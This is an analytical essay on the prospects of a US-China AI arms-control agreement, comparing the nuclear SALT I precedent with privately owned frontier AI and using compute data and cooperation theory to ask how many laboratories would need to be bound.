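# Private AI developers and the prospects of a two-government bargain between the United States and China

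## Why could two governments limit nuclear arms, and what is different about AI?

Arms control is when rival states agree to limit the weapons they build, test or deploy. The United States and the Soviet Union took it up in earnest in the 1960s, and over the following decades they capped their missiles, gave up most missile defences and scrapped whole classes of weapon. Since about 2023, former officials and researchers have asked whether the United States and China could do something similar for artificial intelligence. The two governments have talked about AI but have signed no treaty limiting it. A two-government bargain is an agreement on AI, formal or informal, between those two governments alone.

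The most obvious obstacle to a similar bargain on AI is that companies own the most capable systems, whereas the American and Soviet governments owned the nuclear weapons they limited. These companies compete with one another inside each country, and some publish their systems for anyone to download. How serious this obstacle is depends on how much state ownership helped arms control, and the historical record on that is less clear than the contrast suggests.

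### What the two governments limited in 1972

The first caps on long-range nuclear forces came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT. After two and a half years of negotiation, President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (ABM Treaty) restricted the interceptors, launchers and radars each side hoped to use to shoot down the other's warheads. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years while talks continued. The limits on defenses supported the limits on launchers, because a country that expects its rival to shoot down its missiles has a reason to build more.

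The State Department's (1972) letter submitting both texts to Nixon gives the figures. Each country could keep two ABM sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 launchers at each. Neither could start building more fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles. The United States had 1,054 in operation, while the Soviet Union had about 1,618, including those under construction, which it could finish. The limits at sea were 710 launchers on 44 modern submarines for the United States and 950 on 62 for the Soviet Union, and each country could reach its limit only by replacing older launchers one for one. The Soviet Union had to begin dismantling an old launcher by the time the nuclear submarine carrying its 741st launcher began sea trials.

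Each side also needed a way to verify that the other was keeping the agreement, and Moscow did not want inspectors on Soviet soil. The State Department's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a short history of the talks, mentions intensive research into ways of checking without access to the other side's territory. The negotiators settled on "national technical means", which chiefly meant satellites. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them, and a joint commission considered complaints and ambiguous cases.

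The negotiators also chose to limit something satellites could count. Satellites could photograph missile silos, which are large and take a long time to dig, but could not see how many warheads each missile carried. The Interim Agreement therefore capped launchers but not warheads, and the United States went on converting its silos for the Minuteman III, which could carry three warheads where older models carried one. Even in this favourable case, the competition moved to warheads, which the two sides could not count.

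The United States had begun building an ABM complex near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, but the treaty allowed only the American site in North Dakota. Washington had to stop construction and dismantle what it had built. Because the government owned the complex, it only had to order its own army to do this. No company lost a product, no court had to decide whether the state could forbid a private business to operate, and no other owner could finish the complex.

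### How the state came to own the arsenal

The U.S. Congress had chosen state ownership a quarter of a century earlier, in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The Act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made it the exclusive owner of every plant that could produce enough fissionable material (plutonium or enriched uranium) for a bomb. The Commission also owned the material, whoever had made it; a private researcher who lawfully produced some was compensated but lost title to it. Nobody could make or acquire an atomic weapon without the Commission's authorisation, and the Commission could make one only with the President's express consent, renewed at least once a year. The Act also barred Americans from taking part in producing the material abroad.

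Congress also restricted knowledge. It revoked existing patents on inventions useful only for weapons, and it set penalties up to death for passing on secret weapons data with intent to injure the country. The Act also allowed for an arms agreement long before there was one, by providing that it would yield wherever it conflicted with a later treaty, or with an international agreement that Congress had approved.

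Private firms still did much of the work. Union Carbide, General Electric and DuPont ran production plants for the Commission, and Boeing and Lockheed built missiles for the Air Force and the Navy. But a company that produced fissionable material on contract owned none of the arsenal. Under the Act, it worked in a plant that the Commission owned, could not subcontract without permission, and had to submit to frequent inspection by Commission employees.

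Congress relaxed the rule in August 1964, when it let private firms own the nuclear material that fuels power reactors. Section 20 of the 1964 law, which CustomsMobile reproduces among the notes to the United States Code, preserved the government's existing authority to regulate the material and the plants, and the ban on private nuclear weapons stayed. Government ownership and control usually went together during the Cold War. The 1964 change matters for AI because it shows that a government can give up ownership of a dangerous material and still decide, through licences and inspections, who may hold it and for what purpose.

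The Soviet government had no private owners to dispossess. Despite its name, the Ministry of Medium Machine Building ran the bomb complex. Missiles came from state design bureaus, whose powerful chief designers competed for orders, sometimes bitterly, but the state was their only customer.

### The weapons laboratories as a lobby

None of this meant that either government was united. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1978), two laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, designed every American nuclear weapon. The University of California managed both for the government. Major General William Hoover, who directed military applications at the Department of Energy, described the whole weapons complex to a House subcommittee as a "totally government-owned, integrated industry" with about 35,000 employees, and jokingly invited the members to regard themselves as its board of directors.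 DeWitt (1983), a Livermore physicist who reported the testimony in *Physics Today*, took the comparison seriously and thought the complex behaved like a corporation protecting its business.

His main evidence was the long resistance to a comprehensive test ban, which would forbid all nuclear explosions, including those underground. In 1957 the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence told President Eisenhower that the Soviets could cheat on a ban and that further tests would yield "clean" bombs, free of fallout, within seven years. By 1983 no such bombs had appeared. Studies from the weapons laboratories then suggested that a 300-kiloton explosion in a large underground cavity might produce a seismic signal like that of a one-kiloton explosion. Such doubts helped keep a ban on underground tests out of the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

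DeWitt's most effective example is President Carter, who took office determined to complete a comprehensive test ban treaty. In the summer of 1978, Energy Secretary James Schlesinger took the directors of the two weapons laboratories, Harold Agnew of Los Alamos and Roger Batzel of Livermore, to see Carter, and they argued against the treaty. Progress stopped after the visit. Agnew later claimed credit, saying "We influenced Carter with facts" and that, as a result, Carter did not introduce the treaty as he had planned.

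It seems beyond dispute that the directors opposed the treaty, but less certain that they stopped it. DeWitt wanted a ban and was criticising his own employer, and Agnew had every reason to exaggerate his part. Other evidence also spreads the responsibility more widely. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had advised the defence secretary against a ban in March 1977, more than a year before the meeting, according to their *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980). Burr (2010), in *The Test Ban Challenge*, a collection of declassified documents, counts the weapons laboratories among the powerful opponents inside the government, but also cites the collapse of détente, doubts about detecting secret tests, and a sceptical Congress.

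*Banning nuclear tests*, Kincade's article about Carter's hesitation, describes a shift that may explain why the directors had so much influence. The debate had moved from whether Washington could catch Soviet cheating to whether American bombs would stay reliable without tests. Outside seismologists could dispute claims about detecting cheating, but the bombs' designers were the natural authority on reliability, and a president who overruled them would have had to defend the decision in the Senate.

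Still, the directors could influence the bargain but could not build or sell an arsenal of their own. If Carter had signed a treaty and put it into force, neither laboratory could have kept testing by itself, since the government owned the test site, the plutonium and the bombs. The laboratories also could not have taken their designs to a friendlier country or a richer customer. When the United States did stop testing in 1992, they stopped too, although Burr describes their support for the treaty that President Clinton signed four years later as lukewarm at best.

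### What Kissinger and Allison thought had changed

Governments led the development of nuclear technology, whereas private companies are driving AI. Henry Kissinger, who helped negotiate SALT as Nixon's national security adviser, and Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of the Cold War, drew this contrast in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), and people still cite their version. They judged scientists at Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and a few startups to be far ahead of any comparable government effort, and they expected competing firms to give too little weight to national interests when trading risk against reward. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reported that companies produced 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, while governments produced two. That count is old for this field, but companies have kept the lead.

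These companies also differ from the nuclear contractors. Boeing built a missile because the Air Force ordered it, whereas an AI company decides for itself what to build, raises the money from investors or its own sales, and sells the result to the public. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) likens AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, a general-purpose technology with many civilian uses. Unlike the ABM Treaty, a limit on AI models could take away a product that firms are selling and people are using, and both groups would presumably object.

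A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date. In the AI industry, a laboratory is a company or institute that trains such models, as distinct from weapons laboratories like Los Alamos and Livermore. Training sets the model's weights, an enormous collection of numbers that make the model work. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for download. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, and engineers measure training compute by counting single arithmetic operations, called FLOP.

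The second difference Kissinger and Allison identified was that nuclear weapons are physical objects and can therefore be counted, while AI is digital. A warhead contains plutonium or enriched uranium, which takes a large industrial plant to make, and its owner no longer has it if it is stolen. A thief can copy a file of model weights and leave the original in place. The main remedy of 1972, dismantling launchers, also fails for AI. A satellite can confirm that a launcher has been dismantled, but a laboratory that deletes a file in front of inspectors proves very little, since there may be another copy. Once a developer has released the weights, in the Bulletin's judgement, almost nothing can stop their spread, and users can cheaply remove the safeguards by training the model a little further.

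AI is also harder to inspect than nuclear arms. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a problem inspectors faced under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. They had to tell the forbidden SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The solution was a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads, giving readings that experts from both sides could check against an objective standard. No comparable instrument exists for AI models. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet produce evidence about dangerous behaviour that all their colleagues would accept.

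Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, which comes from specialised chips in large buildings with heavy power supplies, so Kissinger and Allison went too far when they called the essence of AI conceptual. CyberScoop, a trade publication on computer security, treats data and algorithms as all but impossible to control but points out that only a handful of companies make the necessary chips. The data centre is AI's closest equivalent to a missile silo. Monitoring it would have the same weakness as in 1972, because a satellite can find the building but cannot see what the chips inside are computing. Ownership is still different, because, as the Bulletin points out, governments have no monopoly on the chips, the talent or the know-how.

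The third difference Kissinger and Allison identified was speed. SALT produced a five-year freeze after two and a half years of talks, and AI developers can release and replace several generations of models in that time. They concluded that lengthy negotiations were impossible and that restraints had to come early.

Their remedy doesn't fit well with their first point. They put private companies first in their list of differences, but then described the United States and China as the only two AI superpowers and urged President Biden and President Xi to meet and talk. Companies were secondary in this plan. A national commission in Washington would propose mandatory safeguards for them, and each leader would explain to the other how he was keeping his own firms from exporting risks. The plan is coherent, but it assumes that each government can make its firms do what the two leaders agree to.

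### Who must consent and who must obey

The assumption is easier to examine if we distinguish parties from bound actors, since both are commonly called "players". A party is an actor whose consent is needed to make or sustain an agreement. A bound actor must obey the agreement because its government enforces it, whether or not the actor consented. SALT I had two parties and many bound actors, including the construction firms at Malmstrom, the American missile manufacturers and the Soviet design bureaus. Adding fifty more contractors would not have made the negotiation any harder.

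The test ban shows how an actor's consent can become a condition of a treaty. The directors of the weapons laboratories had no vote, but to the extent that Carter would not go ahead over their objections, he needed their consent. The same goes for the Joint Chiefs, and for any group of senators large enough to deny a treaty the two-thirds majority it needs. The Senate rejected Clinton's test ban in 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against.

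The number of AI companies does not by itself determine the number of parties to an agreement. If Washington or Beijing is able and willing to order a laboratory to stop, the laboratory is a bound actor, regardless of its wealth or objections. But if the government lacks the legal power, depends on the laboratory's cooperation, or fears the political consequences of a fight, the laboratory's refusal could cause the agreement to fail. In that case the laboratory is in practice a party, even if the agreement does not name it.

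Some actors will not be party to a bargain between the United States and China, and will be beyond the reach of both governments. These may include a company in another country or somebody running downloaded weights on private machines. Britain, France and China had nuclear weapons in 1972 but signed neither of that year's agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two governments could accept this because the other arsenals were so much smaller than their own. Whether the United States and China could accept outsiders in AI as readily depends on how many organisations can build a frontier model and how far behind the others are.

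## How many organisations can build frontier AI?

Published estimates range from two to about two dozen. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson mentions in passing a race between "around five (perhaps just two—at most a dozen) companies". Charlie Andrade, a student at the University of Kansas, counts about two dozen laboratories in the United States and China in *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a prize essay on the China Focus website. Andrade names nine and cites no source for the total.

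Much of the disagreement is probably about what to count. Few organisations can build the best model in the world. More can match the best models of a year ago, and a great many can modify a model that someone else has published.

### Countries, by share of compute

Counting by country gives the smallest number. The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026) puts 90% of the world's frontier computing power in America and China, and concludes that only those two have real regulatory clout. The article gives no source for the 90%, but it may come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. In May 2025 Epoch estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China had 15%, which add up to about 90%.

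A newer estimate gives the United States and China a smaller combined share. In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records to work out where AI chips had ended up since 2022. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the computing power went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for everyone else, compared with 10% in the earlier estimate.

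Epoch AI converts all AI chips into equivalents of the H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, and estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Eighteen per cent of that would be 3.6 million, about twice what OpenAI was using at the time. The hardware outside the United States and China is therefore enough for a serious competitor, if a single owner could gather it, but at present it is scattered. Epoch AI describes even Germany, Japan and France as marginal in AI clusters. Training is even more concentrated in these two countries. The writer Dror Poleg, using Epoch AI's database of notable models, finds that they account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

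China's share is the least certain number here. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all Chinese compute, which implies a total of around 2 million. The upper estimate would raise that total to about 3 million, still far below that of the United States.

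AI hardware is concentrated in a few companies as well as a few countries. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rent nearly all the compute they use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that when compute is concentrated, fewer governments have to participate for an agreement to be monitored. They also warn that the concentration may not last. Developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites, and a ban on large runs would give violators a reason to use many small data centres of perhaps 5,000 chips each.

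### Laboratories at the frontier and within a year of it

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The table below gives each leading laboratory's top score in Epoch AI's data to May 2026. Mistral's score comes from a slightly earlier edition of the index.

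| Laboratory | Country | Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 157 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 156 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 155 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 152 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | April 2026 | 150 |
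| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146 |
| Mistral AI | France | Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | 135 |

The entries for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral are older models and probably understate what those companies can do now. Moonshot and Z.ai had also released newer models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, by July 2026 (Axios, *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*, 2026). The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's range is 156 to 167 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6, so the ranges of the leading American and Chinese models overlap.

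Four laboratories, all American, scored within five points of the leader, a gap of about four months at the recent pace of progress. Computing power suggests adding a fifth to this group. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates, for December 2025, of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI (xAI's name since it became part of Elon Musk's SpaceX). Ferguson's figure of "around five" therefore looks right for the leading group.

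A year before GPT-5.5 Pro, the best model was OpenAI's o3, with 147 points. Nine laboratories in the table have matched that score or come within a point of it. Andrade also names nine, but includes the Chinese companies Baidu and ByteDance and leaves out Meta and xAI. Combining the two lists and adding MiniMax, another Chinese developer, gives twelve, which is Ferguson's upper limit. Andrade's count of two dozen in the United States and China alone must include laboratories well over a year behind, or ones that Epoch AI has not scored.

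At least ten organisations in Epoch AI's data have published model weights: Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai in China; Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI in the United States; and Mistral in France. But only Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have published a model whose score was no more than a year behind the frontier. Alibaba was slightly further behind. OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 141, about 18 points below its best closed model.

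Nobody seems to have counted the people who could adapt a downloaded model. Adapting one takes some skill and rented chips. Neither developers nor governments keep a register of who has a copy, which matters a good deal for enforcement.

| What is counted | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Countries holding most of the compute | 2, with 82–90% | Epoch AI, October 2026; The Economist, May 2026 |
| Laboratories at the frontier | 4 or 5 | ECI scores to May 2026; compute in December 2025 |
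| Laboratories within a year of the frontier | At least 9, probably about 12 | ECI scores to May 2026, plus developers without a recent score |
| Publishers of open weights | At least 10, of which 3 within a year of the frontier | Epoch AI's lists of models |
| Users able to adapt a downloaded model | Unknown, certainly far more than any figure above | No reliable count |

### How far behind are the followers?

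The lag between leaders and followers determines how long any of these counts stays accurate. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch measures the lag on a given day by finding when the best American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 152 on its release in April 2026. The best American score had stayed at about 150 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153, in November 2025, so the lag was about five months.

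Epoch AI also estimates that open-weight models have been an average of four months, or eight points, behind closed ones since January 2026, compared with three months in an earlier estimate. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, so this comparison mostly involves the same models as the Chinese-American one and does not independently confirm the Chinese lag. The open-weight lag is shorter than the Chinese lag, but it was measured over a later period.

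The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has measured the gap only on cyber tasks. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, the institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had put the gap at six to ten months. This fits Epoch AI's results, although a model can be closer to the frontier in one skill than in others.

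Some analysts measure the gap in scores instead of months. Bloomberg Intelligence found Chinese models 6% behind on leading benchmarks in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. An automated summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index at Caixin Global (2026) gives a gap of 2.7%. Percentages like these are hard to use for arms control because scores bunch together when several models are near the top of a test, and a small difference in score may still take a long time to close.

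Even when the gap between Chinese and American models is measured in months, the estimate depends on the method. The blogger scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that matching a Chinese model with the nearest American model above or below it will either overestimate or underestimate the delay. The blogger prefers to fit smooth trend lines to each country's models, but concedes that this would hide a sudden jump, such as the one Kimi K3 may represent.

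If the lag is four to seven months, Chinese laboratories would reach the level of the five American leaders less than a year after an agreement that stopped only those five. That assumes the Chinese laboratories would keep up their pace, which is doubtful. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs to give it some of the same abilities. To the extent that followers depend on distillation, they can catch up with the leaders more easily than they could overtake them, and they would slow down if the leaders stopped.

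### The falling threshold

Agreements on AI often start from a limit on training compute. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, through better algorithms and data. For this reason, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, accepts that even a cap below the training compute developers commonly use would not halt progress.

Because the reductions compound, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁶ ÷ rᵗ FLOP after t years if the compute it needs fell by a factor of r each year. If r is 3, it would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. If r is 6, it would take about 4.6 × 10²³ after three years. The difference between the two rates grows from twofold after one year to eightfold after three.

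Training costs give a rough idea of how many organisations could reach each level. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) puts the cost of 10²³ FLOP at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. If 10²³ FLOP costs $200,000 and the cost rises in proportion to compute, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $200 million. The five leading American laboratories can afford many times that amount, and Microsoft, Amazon and the largest Chinese technology companies presumably can too. This suggests that ten to fifteen organisations could afford to train a model at that level.

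Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of February 2025. That much compute costs nearly $70 million, which perhaps 20 or 30 organisations could pay.

A training run of 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $7 million. DeepSeek used almost exactly this much compute to train its V3.1 and V3.2-Exp models, and Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai have trained models on a similar scale. Many other companies, some governments and a few groups of universities could also afford it, so the number of organisations that could pay for such a run may be around a hundred.

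Training a model at the lowest level, 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, would cost about $1 million. The Allen Institute for AI, working with the University of Washington and New York University, has already trained a model with this much compute, OLMo 2 13B. Several hundred organisations could probably do the same, and possibly thousands.

These are guesses based on budgets, and they get less reliable further down. The prices cover only the final training run, while most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work. Skill is also scarce, and Ferguson thinks the elite engineers and data scientists number in the hundreds. But AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which would roughly halve the price again over three years.

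The rate of improvement is very uncertain, and estimates based on Epoch AI's table of models vary widely with the models compared. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Two years later, Google's Gemma 3 27B got a somewhat higher score with about a ninth of the compute, which implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of three each year. But Gemma 3 also matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released nine months before it, with about a twelfth of the compute. That would imply a factor of thirty each year, though Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude speculative.

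Models from the same period differ just as much. In early 2025, xAI's Grok 3 scored nearly the same as DeepSeek's R1 but had used almost 90 times the compute. This is a bigger difference than three years of progress would make at the slower of the two rates. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the AI Index, reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B got results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (individual weights), thanks to careful selection of its training data.

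Apparent efficiency gains may be partly overstated, because a developer that trains on a larger model's outputs doesn't pay for the compute that went into the larger model, and a small model may do well on tests without being as capable in general. A rate of three to six times a year is therefore a reasonable assumption for planning, but treaty drafters should not assume it is constant. A fixed limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover a different set of capabilities each year, and a limit that was lowered to keep covering the same capabilities would soon apply to universities.

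### The rising cost of the frontier

The leaders, meanwhile, are using more compute to train their best models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the growth in compute for frontier training runs at a factor of four to five a year, although the data on closed models are thin after early 2025. At that pace, a laboratory that used 10²⁶ FLOP for its best model today would use 6 × 10²⁷ to 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three years. By then a newcomer might reproduce today's model with 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the leader would be using at least 1,700 times as much.

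Very few companies can afford to build frontier AI. OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of one xAI data centre and part of another, so xAI, one of the five leaders, is now renting hardware to a competitor. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and Huawei, the main Chinese chipmaker in its estimates, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

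The leading group could even shrink. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. OpenAI's computing power has roughly quadrupled each year. In a deliberately simple case from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the total, which gives them about 80% within five years. Ferguson's "perhaps just two" would then be the best estimate.

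It may not go that far. The five leaders together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a rich newcomer could still find hardware. More can also be built quickly. Finke cites one frontier data centre that went up in about four months. More importantly, the leaders can't keep growing like this for long. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leaders have absorbed the spare compute, they could keep quadrupling their own only if total spending more than doubled every year. If their growth slows while efficiency keeps improving, more of the dozen laboratories now within a year of the frontier will have a chance to join it. An agreement that named five companies in 2026 could then list the wrong ones well before the end of a five-year freeze like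 the one in SALT I.

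## Does a larger number of parties make a bargain harder?

Most theorists of cooperation think a larger number of parties makes a bargain harder. Their reasons apply to actors that decide for themselves whether to cooperate, so the implications for AI depend on how many companies are parties to a bargain and how many are only bound by it.

### Free riders and prisoners

The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known version of the argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A public good benefits everyone in a group, including those who did nothing to provide it. Olson argued that large groups tend to provide too little of such goods, because each member bears the full burden of its contribution but gets only a share of the benefit. Suppose a laboratory loses 15 by holding back, and its restraint brings the whole group safety worth 100, divided equally. With five laboratories, each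 one's share is 20, so a laboratory gains from holding back even if no other does. With twelve, the share is about 8, so each would rather leave restraint to the others, which economists call free-riding.

Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, applied this reasoning to states, which have no authority above them to enforce their promises. The members of a larger group find it harder to work out what they have in common. The two governments in the Cuban missile crisis were able to do this, but the many governments in the crisis of 1914 were not. A larger group is also more likely to include a member that cares little about the future, misreads the others, or is too weak at home to keep its promises.

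A larger number of parties also makes it harder to punish a cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects do better if both stay silent than if both confess, but each is tempted to confess whatever the other does. If they expect to meet again, each can deter the other by answering confession with confession. Oye considers a case with 20 prisoners, in which any one confession can convict them all. A prisoner who retaliates against one traitor also hurts the 18 who kept quiet, and some of them may retaliate in turn. Similarly, if laboratories respond to a breach of a training limit by ignoring the limit themselves, the agreement collapses. A fine or a loss of chips would hurt only the violator, but somebody must have the power to impose it.

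Governments can try to make a bargain easier by including fewer parties. Oye warns that this usually reduces the gains and harms outsiders, who may then try to undermine the deal. A smaller deal can work for trade, because two countries can open their markets to each other and benefit whatever the rest do. It works less well for an embargo on a critical technology, which a single supplier can defeat. A limit on dangerous AI would have the same weakness if one unrestrained laboratory were enough to cause the harm.

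### Two calculations

If each of *n* actors keeps an agreement with probability 0.95, whatever the others do, the probability that all of them keep it is 0.95ⁿ. That is 0.90 for two actors, 0.54 for 12 and 0.29 for 24. For 24 actors to be as dependable as two, each would have to keep the agreement with probability 0.996.

This calculation assumes that the actors are equally reliable, that they act independently, and that a single violation ruins the agreement. Independence is doubtful, because news of a breakthrough could tempt all of them at once. If the twelve actors always cheated together or not at all, the probability that all complied would be 0.95, the same as for one actor. If no two ever cheated at the same time, it would be 0.40. The single-violation assumption matters just as much. If an agreement among 24 actors could survive two violations, it would hold with probability 0.88,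 almost the same as an agreement between two actors that could survive none.

The second calculation comes from the economics of cartels. In the standard repeated price-setting game, *n* identical firms agree to keep prices high and split a total profit of π equally in each period. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market and earns nearly π once. The others then start a price war, after which nobody earns anything. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one dollar of profit in the next period. Keeping the agreement is worth

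π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / [n(1 − δ)],

and this is at least π only if δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. The more firms there are, the smaller each one's share and the more patient each must be.

| Number of actors | Probability that all comply, at 0.95 each | Lowest discount factor that sustains restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 24 | 0.29 | 0.96 |

The game assumes that everybody notices cheating after one period, so the number of firms that can sustain restraint depends on how long a period lasts. If firms value next year's profit at 80% of this year's and need a year to discover a cheat, at most five of them can sustain restraint. If they need only a month, the discount factor per period rises to about 0.98 and the maximum rises to 54. Fast verification can therefore make up for a large number of firms, and in principle any number can sustain restraint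 if they are patient enough.

Restraint may be harder in AI than in a cartel, regardless of the number of parties, because a laboratory that secretly trains a much better model might keep its lead, while a firm that undercuts its rivals loses its advantage when they respond. Oye mentions the objection that cooperation unravels when the players know which round is the last, but he thinks it matters little to governments because they rarely know. This would be less reassuring to someone who expects the first superintelligent system to settle the contest for good.

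### The rival who gains more

There is also an argument that more parties make a bargain easier. Realists in international relations hold that states care about relative gains, so a state may refuse a deal that benefits it because its rival would benefit more. The political scientist Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that this concern weakens as the number of states grows.

For example, suppose a state judges a deal by its own gain minus the average gain of all other states, and a deal would give it 3 and its partner 4. If only those two states exist, its relative gain is −1, so it refuses. If there are also three bystanders who gain nothing, the average gain of the others falls to 1. The state's relative gain is then 2, which is better than the 0 it would get by refusing, so it accepts.

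Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, objects that analyses like Snidal's depend on two hidden, inaccurate assumptions. The example above does assume that the state worries equally about all the others, which doesn't fit this case. Washington and Beijing worry mainly about each other, and the presence of France or Japan is unlikely to ease either's concern about the other's gains. So a bargain between only these two has the lowest negotiating costs, but they are also the two states most afraid of each other's gains.

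### Who has to agree at home?

So far each government has counted as one player. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, argued that leaders play a two-level game. They bargain with foreign governments and, at the same time, with the ministries, legislators and interest groups at home whose support they need. He uses "ratification" for any domestic decision needed to endorse or carry out an agreement, whether or not anyone votes. If a government promises austerity to the International Monetary Fund and the country's labour unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed. Ratification is not limited to democracies. Japan's military, for example, had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930. By this definition, a laboratory whose help the government needed could withhold ratification of an AI agreement by refusing to cooperate.

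Putnam uses the term "win-set" for the set of agreements that a country's domestic actors would accept. A deal is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap, so domestic groups that are hard to please make agreement less likely. They also make an agreement less credible, because a government may break its word when it cannot get its promise accepted at home. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, and the other side may be unable to distinguish it from deliberate cheating. If an American laboratory broke a training limit, Beijing would have to guess whether Washington had been unable to stop it or had chosen not to.

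But domestic divisions can also make a bargain easier. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised extra stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised to pursue faster growth, and President Carter promised to free American oil prices. They kept nearly all of these promises. Putnam found that in each government a powerful minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and used the foreign pressure to win the argument at home. A laboratory that privately wanted limits on AI could play the same role.

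The number of domestic actors also matters less than their preferences. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is required to change the status quo. More veto players generally make change harder. But Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, adds that a new veto player makes no difference if its position lies between those of existing ones. The existing players "absorb" it, because it would never block a change they all preferred.

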